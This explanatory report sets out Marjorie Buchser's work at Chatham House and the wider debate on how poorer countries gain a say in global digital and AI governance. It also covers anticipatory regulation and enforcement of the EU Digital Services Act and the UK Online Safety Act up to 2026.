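# Marjorie Buchser on inclusive global governance of AI and digital technology

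## Who is Marjorie Buchser, and which texts carry these arguments?

Marjorie Buchser is a technology policy specialist who set up the Digital Society Initiative at Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London, and ran it from 2018. The Initiative studies who makes the rules for digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, run online services that people use almost everywhere, while the laws on those services stop at national borders. In *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation*, Afina, Buchser and colleagues (2024) observed that governments have no single major international institution for negotiating such laws, outside the bodies that set technical standards. Chatham House's publications on the subject from 2021 to 2024 repeat the same complaints: poorer countries have little say, regulators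 know less than the companies they regulate, and national laws are diverging.

Buchser signed a small share of that work, and the main signed piece has five other co-authors. Much of the rest was published under colleagues' names or anonymously, so attributing specific arguments to Buchser takes some care.

### From the World Economic Forum to UNESCO

Buchser holds two Swiss master's degrees, one in comparative and international studies from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich and one in political and social sciences from the University of Lausanne. From 2009 to 2015, Buchser worked for the World Economic Forum in Geneva and New York, according to the Chatham House profile *Marjorie Buchser*, leading digital innovation projects and managing the Technology Pioneer Programme, a scheme for promising young companies. Buchser then spent a year at Purpose, an agency that runs social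 campaigns, developing campaigns on digital inclusion, climate change and migration for public and private clients. Buchser also advises Democracy Club, a non-partisan British group that wants to improve democracy through digital tools and transparency. This background is more in organising and campaigning than in academic research.

The profile gives Buchser's present title as consulting fellow. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly gathering under the United Nations where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy, posted a newer biography for its 2025 meeting. By then Buchser was a senior consultant at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, working in the section for freedom of expression and the safety of journalists to help put UNESCO's Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms into practice. Buchser also remained a senior adviser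 and associate fellow at Chatham House, having joined nearly a decade earlier, around 2016. An undated listing, *Marjorie Buchser*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also names Buchser as an observer in ONE AI, the OECD's expert network on AI.

### The Digital Society Initiative

Robin Niblett, then the director of Chatham House, opened a public event in late 2019 by saying that the institute had set up the Initiative about a year and a half earlier, which means roughly the middle of 2018, and that Buchser ran it. According to Chatham House's transcript, he said the institute created it because technology had become part of every field of policy. All the institute's research areas already touched on technology, and the Initiative was meant to bring that work together.

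One speaker at the event was Casper Klynge, whom Denmark had sent to Silicon Valley as an ambassador to the technology industry. He said Denmark had done this because the big companies' influence on Danish society now rivalled that of foreign states in some respects, and it wanted to learn what the companies were doing and press its views on them.

Chatham House now calls the group the Digital Society Programme, though its publications still used the older name in January 2024. Chatham House's *Digital Society Programme* lists research areas including the governance of AI, data security, disinformation, digital public infrastructure and the inclusivity of technology policy. The director is Alex Krasodomski, who came from the London think tank Demos (Chatham House, *Alex Krasodomski*). At an IGF workshop in December 2022, Krasodomski introduced the Initiative as a group that works with governments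 to promote technology that is open, equitable and respectful of democratic values. Krasodomski also said that keeping the internet open and global would take a solution that was both multilateral and multistakeholder (IGF, transcript of *Do Diverging Platform Regulations Risk an Open Internet?*, 2022).

### Multilateral, multistakeholder, inclusive

In a multilateral process, governments make rules together, usually inside an international organisation. One example is the UN's Open-Ended Working Group on cybersecurity. Any member state may join it, and more than 100 have taken part, according to Chatham House's *Reflections on building more inclusive global governance* (2021).

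In a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. In the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, over 50 countries work with intergovernmental organisations and private companies to coordinate capacity-building, which means providing the training, staff and money that let a government or group take part in making and enforcing rules.

The Global South is a loose name for the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. These countries have very different resources, and writers on technology policy seldom say which countries they mean.

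Inclusive governance, the hardest of these terms to define, here means arrangements that give under-represented states and non-state groups a real part in shaping decisions. The people whom Chatham House consulted in 2020 stressed that attendance is not enough, and the UN climate talks show why. By 2018 the talks had admitted over 2,200 non-governmental organisations as observers, but an observer can attend and lobby without taking any part in the decision.

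The term also covers two aims, including more states and including more kinds of participant, and a process can meet one without the other. An open UN working group can admit every government and still exclude companies and campaigners. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise includes companies, but its 50-odd countries make up only about a quarter of the UN's membership.

### How a convening institute works

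Chatham House brings officials, executives and campaigners together and has a publishing arm, but it makes no rules and has no vote anywhere. Many of its meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but bars them from revealing the speaker's identity or employer. An official can therefore try out an idea without committing a government to it. However, outsiders can't trace the idea afterwards, which makes the institute's influence hard to measure and hides what its own staff said.

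In 2022 Chatham House and Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights and technology, collected 55 laws and bills on platform regulation from around the world. Such laws place duties on online services such as social networks. That December the two organisations presented early results at the IGF in Addis Ababa. The IGF's record of the session lists Buchser first among five organisers and describes the discussion as input for a Chatham House report. Yasmin Afina, then a researcher at Chatham House, showed the audience three provisional groups of laws and asked for corrections. The published paper has five groups, though the change may have had nothing to do with the session.

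Afina (2023), a short article in *Digital platform regulation*, appeared after the workshop and announced the longer paper that followed. Three of its four closing recommendations repeat points from the IGF session report, in places almost word for word. One of them asks governments to show more political will to include civil society. Within three months, a point raised by some panellists in Addis Ababa had become advice to policymakers on the website of a well-known institute. This is roughly the influence that convening has in practice, though ministers may not act on the advice.

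The workshop also gives a small indication of how inclusive the institute itself is. Five of the six speakers on the programme came from the UN's Latin American, African or Asia-Pacific groups, while all five organisers had registered under the Western group.

### The texts and their authors

In 2020, during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Buchser chaired a webinar that Chatham House lists as *Big Data, AI and Pandemics*. The opening remarks are the clearest example of Buchser speaking directly about these subjects. According to Chatham House's transcript, Buchser said that the crisis had sped up the use of surveillance technology to monitor infections and enforce lockdowns, and that it was essential for the resulting digitalisation not to be misused and to be "deployed for the benefit of all". Buchser was stating a view here, though hardly anyone on the panel would have disputed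 it.

The rest of Buchser's part consists of questions. Buchser asked Marietje Schaake, of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, whether the public had consented to the changes under way. Another question was whether emergency tools would become permanent for lack of sunset clauses, the provisions that end a measure on a set date. Buchser also asked whether authoritarian countries might be better placed to use such tools, because democracies set more store by consent and transparency. It would be a mistake to read these as positions. Buchser presented the point about authoritarian countries as something that had come up in discussion, and asked whether Schaake agreed with it. (Schaake's answer was that governments tend to use technology as an extension of the way they already govern.)

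The guests also made proposals. Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder of New York University's Governance Lab, described seven barriers to sharing data between those who hold it and those who could act on it, including the lack of an agreed governance framework and of staff with the authority to share. Schaake warned that a contact-tracing app could gradually be put to other uses, with companies demanding to see passengers' profiles before letting them board a plane.

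In 2020–21, Chatham House ran a series of data roundtables with the Oliver Wyman Forum, which belongs to a management consultancy, on how to use data more widely while protecting people's rights. The Forum's *Laying the Groundwork for Data's Future* sets out the aims and format but quotes no participants, so nothing in it can be attributed to Buchser. The organisers say they brought together senior industry leaders, policymakers and "emerging innovators", but don't mention civil society groups.

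The April 2021 synthesis paper *Reflections on building more inclusive global governance* draws on six sets of roundtables that Chatham House held between February and July 2020, one of them on digital governance, and on additional interviews. The institute then held a public event to support the paper's launch. Laurie Dundon, a project consultant, drafted the text. The acknowledgements thank Niblett; Renata Dwan, the deputy director; Ruma Mandal, head of the International Law Programme; and unnamed research colleagues who sat in on the discussions. The Digital Society Initiative was one of six programmes that contributed expertise. Buchser may well have attended the discussions but is not named in the paper as a contributor.

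The synthesis paper is hard to attribute to anyone, because Chatham House states that the views in it are those of participants, do not reflect a consensus among them, and are not the institute's position. Buchser's only signed link to it is a later paper she co-wrote with Afina and others. They report that two-thirds of the regimes they studied lacked multistakeholder participation, and they cite the synthesis paper on the open questions of whom to include and when. Because the later paper relies on the roundtables only for that point, co-signing it falls well short of endorsing all ten insights in the synthesis.

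On 27 April 2021, Chatham House published *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?*, a three-minute opinion article in favour of regulation that adapts as technology changes. The institute calls such pieces "expert comments" and normally publishes them under the expert's name, but this one has no confirmed byline. Wired-Gov, a public-sector news website, reposted the opening a day later, also without an author's name. Buchser is a plausible author or co-author because the article covers the Initiative's subject, but that doesn't prove she wrote it.

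A name's absence from the institute's website is also weak evidence that the person didn't contribute. The web page for the 2024 platform paper lists only Afina, although six people signed the paper itself. The February 2023 comment also lists only Afina, and it too may have had other contributors. Until a full byline turns up, the 2021 comment is best attributed to Chatham House and the 2023 one to Afina.

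*Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation*, published in January 2024, is the most solid of these texts. It is a full research paper on the 55 laws and bills as they stood in October 2022, and its title page lists Yasmin Afina, Marjorie Buchser, Alex Krasodomski, Jacqueline Rowe, Nikki Sun and Rowan Wilkinson. Global Partners Digital (2024) noted on publication that Rowe was the contributor from the partner organisation.

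Chatham House states in its publications that it holds no opinions of its own and that the authors are responsible for the content, so this paper, unlike the 2021 texts, has identifiable people behind its argument. Buchser is one of six. The names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who did most of the work or who wrote which chapter. Krasodomski, Afina and Rowe presented the research at the Addis Ababa workshop. As a co-author, Buchser shares responsibility for the paper's conclusions, but nobody outside the team can say which ones Buchser proposed.

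## Why do poorer countries have little say over digital rules, and what would change that?

Chatham House addresses this question most fully in its April 2021 synthesis paper, which does not credit Buchser as an author. The paper reports the views of participants in the 2020 roundtables, not the institute's position. Most of the roundtables covered other subjects, so several of the best examples come from climate and environmental talks.

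### How countries lose influence

Poorer countries have little say partly because digital rules are discussed in so many forums. In a closed discussion, one participant told Chatham House that 23 major institutional regimes dealt with cyber governance, and another put the number of processes on internet governance and digital policy at more than 1,000. These remarks are better taken as an indication of scale than as exact counts. A foreign ministry with a handful of digital specialists has to ignore nearly all of these processes.

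Powerful states dominate everyday diplomacy partly because they have enough diplomats to follow slow, labour-intensive talks. Many developing countries are short of money, staff and officials who know the subject. Attending talks is also expensive, since most multilateral organisations have their headquarters in rich countries. In a May 2026 policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Aishwarya Narayanan and a colleague wrote that visas are another obstacle to attending UN talks on AI in Geneva and New York.

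When poorer countries are absent from negotiations, this also affects which topics are discussed. In UN discussions of cyberspace, advanced economies concentrate on hard security threats, while countries from the Global South often care more about cybercrime. A delegation that joins late may find others have already chosen the topics, which gives its government less reason to pay for the next trip.

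Even governments and groups that attend may only get to comment. Summits now come with side events, listening sessions and outreach tours, but officials can settle the main points among themselves before holding any of these.

African representatives also objected that millions of future internet users in Africa's fast-growing population will live under digital rules that today's powers are writing without them. Giving more weight to countries with many users or large technology markets would not help these people, because they are not online yet.

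### Twenty-five states or all of them

The UN's work on cybersecurity shows how much the rules on who can join matter. Its Group of Governmental Experts had 25 member states, including the United States, China and Russia. Only four were African: Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco and South Africa. The group focused from the start on international security and military threats, and in 2015 its members agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace.

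Russia launched the rival Open-Ended Working Group for its own geostrategic reasons. But because the group was open to every UN member, countries from the Global South could use it to raise their own priorities, an outcome nobody had planned.

It is less clear what they gained, since the turnout of more than 100 states does not show whose proposals survived. Chatham House also reported in 2021 that the UN had been unable to move beyond the broad norms of 2015. The regional organisations OAS (Organization of American States) and ASEAN (Association of Southeast Asian Nations) had made stronger pledges, but experts doubted that either had the capacity to carry them out.

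### Why open forums can favour the rich

Companies and campaigners also need staff and money to follow a process for years, so inviting them does not solve the problem. Participants said the usual attendees were certain states, corporations with their own policy departments, and well-funded NGOs. Microsoft had even set up a UN affairs office in New York. Small NGOs struggle with the paperwork for observer status, and some governments try to arrange the membership of delegations to suit their own policies.

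Organisers make this worse by sorting everyone into government, private sector and civil society. A start-up in Nairobi and a multinational in California then both count as private sector, and a large international NGO can take the place meant for local associations. Participants warned that without a deliberate effort to include people from the Global South, multistakeholder initiatives can widen global inequalities.

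It is also hard to reach decisions in large forums. Thousands of people attend the Internet Governance Forum each year, but it has a mandate only for discussion, and critics call it "outcome-lite". When a forum produces little, governments and companies stop coming, and civil society groups may be left talking only to each other.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's naming system, does make decisions. Its community of companies, technical experts and others works out policies by consensus, and its board rarely vetoes them. ICANN shows that a multistakeholder body can hold real authority, at least over a narrow technical task. But this requires an elaborate structure of councils, committees and voting procedures, which is probably hard to follow for anyone without full-time staff, and members still argue about who represents whom.

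So poorer countries often face a choice between open forums that decide little and decision-making bodies that are closed or costly to follow. There are exceptions. The Alliance of Small Island States negotiated as a bloc in the UN climate talks, which are among the largest international negotiations. It was crucial to the 2015 Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and it fought for the agreement to recognise loss and damage, the harm that climate change is already doing to vulnerable countries.

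### Remedies

The cheapest remedy is to involve people earlier, before officials settle on a text. Denmark was testing this at home with a youth council that contributed to the climate ministry's daily policy work. Funding also helps, and the South Centre brief called for future AI events to set aside money for developing countries to take part. Travel grants help people attend, but they don't give a ministry the staff to prepare a position beforehand and pursue it afterwards.

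Capacity-building is meant to fill that gap. Norway worked with Southeast Asian countries to restrict trade in plastic waste through a 2019 amendment to the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste. Norway then funded projects to build the region's capacity to deal with plastic pollution. Australia has run capacity-building on cyber norms in the Asia-Pacific.

Donors usually have aims of their own. Chatham House openly described this kind of aid as a way to spread norms among like-minded states. An official who learns to apply a donor's rules may apply them better without having any more say in writing them. Training in research and negotiation would do more for inclusion than training in compliance, though it might produce officials who disagree with the donor.

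Some participants favoured regional or small-group agreements, which can later grow. Their usual example was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 countries signed in 1947. Meetings closer to home cost less, and neighbours often share priorities. But a small group may write rules that latecomers have to accept.

### What officials in developing countries said they needed

An Oxford survey from about the same time helps check this diagnosis. For *Digital technology governance*, Phillips, Kira and colleagues (2020) surveyed 105 specialists between February and August 2019, 41% of them government officials. Of the 74 whom the researchers could match to a country's income level, 68 were experts on low- or middle-income countries. They also conducted eight interviews and held focus groups with officials from Djibouti, Gabon, Kenya and Rwanda.

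For each of their top priorities, respondents chose one or two main obstacles:

| Policy area | Most-cited obstacle | Lack of international cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and skills | Funding or resources (66%) | 11% |
| Telecoms and infrastructure | Funding or resources (60%) | 12% |
| Disinformation | Political (72%) | 15% |
| Data sharing | Technical (47%) | 19% |
| Market competition | Political (62%) | 22% |
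| Privacy and data protection | Political (47%) | 24% |
| Intellectual property | Political (42%) | 25% |
| Cybersecurity | Technical (46%) | 32% |
| Taxation of digital assets | Political (61%) | 35% |

Lack of international cooperation was not the main obstacle in any area, and it mattered least for jobs and infrastructure, which experts on developing countries ranked among the highest priorities. This weakens the case that these countries most need more say at the UN, since laying cables and training workers mainly requires money.

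The survey doesn't refute the complaint about exclusion, though, because a country can suffer more from a lack of funds and still have no say in the rules it follows. Of the 68 respondents who gave a clear answer, 42 said international cooperation would help their country reach its goals, 24 said it would help in certain areas, and two said no. But Phillips and colleagues suggested that many officials see their countries as "agenda takers" and associate international cooperation only with topics that rich countries have already put on the agenda. One respondent from India described international guidance that favoured leaving electronic payments entirely to private companies, when India wanted to build its own national system.

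The survey lends most support to two remedies, capacity-building and regional cooperation. About three-quarters of respondents wanted international bodies to finance capacity-building, while fewer than half saw political agreements as a useful role for those bodies. In the interviews and focus groups, officials and experts repeatedly raised regional cooperation. Half the specialists on sub-Saharan Africa named Rwanda as a model for technology policy, compared with 6% of the others.

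The sample is small, and only six respondents were experts on a rich country, so comparisons between rich and poor countries are shaky. The "political obstacles" category did not separate domestic from international politics, although Phillips and colleagues interpreted it as domestic.

### Does inclusion leave power where it is?

A more basic objection is that inclusion may be the wrong goal. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, cited the Chatham House paper on the crisis of confidence in global governance, but doubted that Northern institutions' efforts at inclusion would resolve it. Png described a "paradox of participation", in which people are included in the right proportions but the harms they suffer continue. Reform should therefore be judged by whether it redistributes resources, control of the agenda and the power to decide.

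Many of Png's examples are problems that AI ethics forums don't usually address, so a government could attend every meeting on responsible AI without changing them. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, used election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies. Companies hire low-paid workers in the Global South to label the data that AI systems learn from, but expert discussions of AI exclude these workers. Non-African telecoms companies own most of Africa's undersea cables, fibre networks and data centres.

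Defenders of inclusion can reasonably reply that weak states have sometimes used a seat in negotiations to win something substantial. The small island states did so in Paris by forming a coalition inside a UN process. Png recommends the same method, citing the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and calls inclusion a first step, not a mistake. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because the Chatham House participants distinguished having a seat from having a part in decisions.

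The reply works less well for infrastructure, because a vote in Geneva does not change who owns a data centre. Giving a government more say also does not always give its citizens more say. Png cites Kenya's national digital identity system, which the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged in court over privacy and discrimination.

### Decisions or attendance, 2020 to 2026

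In June 2020 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, published a roadmap for digital cooperation. At a Chatham House webinar that month, *The UN’s Vision for a Digital Future* (2020), his adviser Fabrizio Hochschild traced it to a 2017 lunch where the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland brought Guterres together with business leaders, campaigners and technology experts. Guterres then set up an advisory panel led by Jack Ma, the Chinese technology billionaire, and Melinda Gates, with members of 20 nationalities. Hochschild said the top priority was universal access, since half the world was still offline. Poorer countries shared that priority, but the roadmap consisted of the secretary-general's recommendations and gave them no decisions to make.

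Poorer countries had a formal say in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, because every member state has one vote in the Assembly. The Compact committed the UN to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly can settle real questions by vote, such as who sits on the panel, whose members it approved by 117 to 2 in February 2026. But its resolutions on AI do not bind the states and companies that build the technology.

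The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) defines the Dialogue modestly, as a platform for discussion that meets for up to two days a year. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a summary together. The Assembly adopted funded participation as a remedy but did not guarantee the funds. Travel support for people from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions, and the secretariat has to work within existing resources.

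Chairing a meeting doesn't guarantee control of the result either. When ministers from the G20 group of large economies met in Cape Town in September 2025, under South Africa's presidency, the United States rejected the proposed declaration on the digital economy. According to Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building*, South Africa had to issue a chair's declaration instead, which did not commit the whole G20.

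India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in its series held in the Global South. According to the South Centre brief, more than half a million people attended, with delegations from over 100 countries and international organisations, and by March 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration. The brief praised the summit for putting developing countries' concerns at the centre. India and its partners clearly shaped the agenda, which covered access to computing power, skills and many languages. But the declaration is aspirational, and the accompanying collaborative platforms are largely voluntary. At the summit, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for AI in developing countries, which was still a proposal when the brief came out in May.

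The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador said many states were eager "to finally have a say". The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, so about 30 of the UN's 193 members seem to have stayed away, although *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described all 193 as sitting at the same table.

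Before the meeting, organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, so their priorities differed from those of the companies and campaigners who were supposed to complement them. Most other groups put safety first. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on the international-law blog EJIL:Talk!, found that only one recurring theme in the statements, access to AI technology, might produce commitments. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights, but the Group of 77 and China did not.

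Poorer states therefore influenced the discussion in Geneva, but they made no decisions there. The next session, in New York in May 2027, could go further because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues. Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more.

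Ten days after the Geneva meeting, China offered another route. On 16 July, 29 countries, including 10 African and 12 Asian ones, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The new body is outside the UN system. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South, and Guterres told the same conference, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

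Founding members of an intergovernmental body could gain a say in its decisions, depending on its voting rules and who controls the budget. Xinhua's account of the founding agreement doesn't cover either. China provides the headquarters, the initiative and the training places, so its partners may end up taking part on Chinese terms.

Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argued that states with little capacity now choose among American, Chinese and UN models, and that this choice has come to look like their only power. The American side includes Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Some states have avoided committing to one side. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later.

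## Why do regulators fall behind technology companies, and can they plan ahead?

Countries that gain a real say over digital rules still have to write rules that work, which even rich governments struggle to do. *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?*, an April 2021 Chatham House comment with no confirmed author, gave three reasons: technology changes faster than law, regulators know too little about the systems that companies design, and those systems cross borders. It proposed anticipatory governance, which means designing regulation to adapt as technology changes instead of reacting to each harm after it appears.

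### Why regulators fall behind

Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, described the pacing problem in 2011 as a growing gap between fast-moving science and technology and slower legal and ethical oversight. In his account, public demand for new technology and political inertia both widen the gap. As a result, a law may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

The UK illustrates the problem, although Chatham House presented the UK's proposals as part of the solution. Ministers first proposed an online safety law in 2017, but Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until October 2023, according to *Regulatory capacity capture* (Neudert, 2023). Fast-moving technology was partly responsible, but the pandemic, Brexit, leadership crises and a long dispute over content that is harmful but legal also delayed the bill. In July 2026, the extra rules for the largest social networks from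 Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, were still only drafts, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom publishes proposals to tackle scam adverts and improve user-to-user platform safety*.

The knowledge gap is hardest to close where it matters most. Chatham House gave the example of the algorithms that social media companies use to promote content, which governments and researchers could barely examine. Neudert found the same in interviews with 34 people from the British government, regulators, industry and civil society between March and December 2021. Officials had no access to the companies' algorithms, code or product tests, and only limited access to data on how users behaved. Companies regularly refused requests for more, including about how particular policies affected anti-vaccine content. One interviewee said that regulators know what is in every pack of cigarettes,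 whereas each person on social media sees something different and nobody outside the company knows why.

These interviews also cast doubt on Chatham House's claim in the comment that extensive consultation on the EU and UK proposals had helped to bridge the gap between companies and policymakers. Neudert's interviewees, speaking in the same year, complained that the companies used meetings to pass on favourable information and leave out the risks. Two said that company staff had given different policymakers conflicting information to suit each one's preferences. Only five of the 34 worked for technology companies, so this is largely the view of officials and critics, but they were the people the consultation was supposed to inform.

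Borders make enforcement harder even when a regulator knows what is wrong. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that fines can be particularly difficult to recover from overseas sites with no UK assets. Under current law, according to Griffiths (2026), Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or cut off its British income only while the site is still breaking the rules. A foreign site can therefore avoid such an order by shutting out British visitors, even if it leaves its fine unpaid.

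### Rules designed to change

Chatham House's main example of anticipatory governance was the EU's Digital Services Act, then still a proposal. The Act combines binding duties, such as transparency, with codes of conduct that leave companies some choice over how to meet those duties. Officials and companies can revise a code fairly easily when technology changes, without waiting for a new law.

The UK bill dealt with companies' systems and procedures instead of single posts. Carnegie UK, a foundation that had drafted its own bill a year before the government did, told Parliament that it wanted to regulate how services distribute content, not to censor individual items. Under this approach, a regulator would ask why a recommendation system keeps showing self-harm videos to teenagers and what the company has done about it. The regulator could ask the same question about types of video that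 don't exist yet. A company's duties can also vary with its size and reach.

France, Norway and the UK were using regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new AI or personal-data system under a regulator's supervision. The regulator sees how the system works before the public depends on it. But companies usually choose whether to apply, so regulators learn little from sandboxes about the firms that don't.

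People have long doubted that anyone can plan ahead in this way. About forty years ago, the British academic David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easy to change while it is new, when nobody yet knows what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. The Azure Forum's *Emerging AI governance for international security* calls this a Catch-22.

The systems approach avoids the first half of the dilemma by requiring companies to keep looking for risks, so lawmakers do not have to predict them. It does less about the second half. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, which were by then central to the companies' business.

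### How one duty produces information

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, applies its strictest duties to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* explains that these platforms must regularly assess and reduce "systemic risks", a broad category that includes illegal content and threats to elections, public health and the safety of minors.

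Suppose the Commission suspects that an online marketplace's recommendations are steering shoppers towards illegal goods. It can buy some of the goods, but it can't easily tell from outside what the recommendation system is doing. The company has a duty to investigate its own system and document its methods and findings. The Commission can then check that record for gaps and punish the company for any it finds.

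This happened to Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace. The Commission found that Temu's assessment relied on general information about e-commerce and did not examine the risks of its own service, including whether its recommendations amplified illegal products, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Commission fined Temu €200 million.

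In October 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which Temu will study that question, along with how sellers use its features to promote illegal listings. Temu must also use reliable metrics to check whether its countermeasures work, and it has four months to produce an interim assessment. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists the commitments. So far, the Commission has learned from the duty what Temu had failed to investigate. Temu will do the measuring itself, and the results should follow in early 2027.

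### What enforcement has achieved

In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. Stan (2026) reported in *AliExpress fine* that this was the largest fine under the Act up to then. The Commission has also issued preliminary findings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over scam advertisements and over children under 13 using its services. These findings are not final, and Meta can still contest them.

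British penalties have often been much smaller, although the law allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, and another £30,000 for not answering a legally binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The second fine is small, but in 2021 a company could ignore an official's questions without penalty. The social network X must now send the regulator quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag, and it has submitted the first (Ofcom, 2026).

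Chatham House's claim that flexible rules are easier to update has held up fairly well. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). In November, it announced in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) that it had tightened its rules again. Ofcom issued these rules itself, three years after Parliament passed the Act, which had taken six years to get through.

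### Do companies end up writing their own duties?

Under co-regulation, the state sets duties and companies work out much of the detail. Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A company that supplies most of the evidence, comments on the draft code and writes its own risk assessment has many chances to make its duties easier to meet. Technology companies also fund fact-checkers and watchdogs, whose staff then advise the government. Maria Luisa Stasi of the free-expression group Article 19 told Neudert that the head of a big company could feel some relief at the British proposals, because the company might lose a little money and have to "tick a few more boxes", but its business model would be safe.

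Neudert took the risk seriously but concluded that the Online Safety Act could still work. The companies have most of the data, money and skilled staff, so the state gains more by making them use these resources for public ends than by trying to match them. This depends on whether Ofcom is able and willing to enforce the law.

Meta's case supports this reply. The Commission called Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" partly because the company had not properly considered outside evidence on how many young children use its services. Regulators can therefore reject a company's account when independent research exists. This will be harder with a new product that nobody outside the company has studied. Audits may not provide the missing evidence, because companies can withhold information from auditors they dislike, as Neudert noted from earlier research.

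*Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, offers a different defence of flexible "soft law", meaning guidance and codes without the force of legislation. It treats soft law as the second-best option in a country where traditional regulation is unlikely to succeed. That may describe the United States, where the First Amendment also limits what the government can do about speech. The argument is weaker in Europe, where legislatures have passed binding laws and can use codes to supplement them.

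### Models from rich countries

Chatham House wanted governance to be both inclusive and anticipatory, but the examples in its comment come from the EU, the UK, France, Norway, the G7 and the OECD. The inclusion it praised in the European and British proposals was mainly contact between officials and technology companies. It conceded that not all states have the institutions to run such schemes or hold the costly consultations they involve, and it recommended capacity-building.

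In 2021 the British government set aside over £110 million to pass and implement its online safety law, an amount few poorer countries could spend. Neudert chose to study the UK partly because it is a high-capacity state, yet still found it short of information and other resources.

Regulators in smaller economies also have less leverage. Temu has good reason to cooperate with the Commission, because it wants to keep selling in one of the world's richest markets. If a small country demanded the same study, Temu might ignore the demand or leave the market. If Ofcom has trouble collecting fines from abroad, a regulator in a smaller economy will probably have more trouble.

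Poorer countries can get some of the benefit for free. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish versions of their risk assessments, which an official in Nairobi can read as easily as one in Brussels. But the assessments cover risks in the EU, and the Act doesn't require companies to study what their services do in Swahili.

### Proposals for AI

In June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Chatham House published *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity*, a comment on similar problems in AI. Afina (2023) is its only named author, so there is no basis for crediting Buchser with its proposals.

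Afina wanted to start from existing law, notably human rights law, and fill the gaps creatively. Governments would then not have to negotiate every principle from scratch. But human rights law does not specify how to test an AI model or how often. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that general legal principles are not enough, and that AI needs its own rules because it is opaque and acts with some autonomy. The two positions are compatible, since Afina also thought new institutions might be necessary.

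One possible model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale and watches for side effects afterwards. Afina was interested in combining a gradual launch, risk assessment and continuous auditing. The review would cover both safety and social effects, such as the reported exploitation of Kenyan workers who filtered traumatic material out of ChatGPT's training data.

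Afina did not say whether the regulator could refuse a launch. That power would help with the knowledge gap, because a company that needs permission has a strong reason to hand over its test results. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing the developers of advanced AI, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring approval before release.

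The EU took a different route with its AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but after ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers had to add duties for general-purpose models before the Act became law in 2024. They left much of the detail to a Code of Practice. According to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*, the EU official Juha Heikkilä described the code as a way to keep the rules flexible and up to date. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, though it must still comply with the Act itself.

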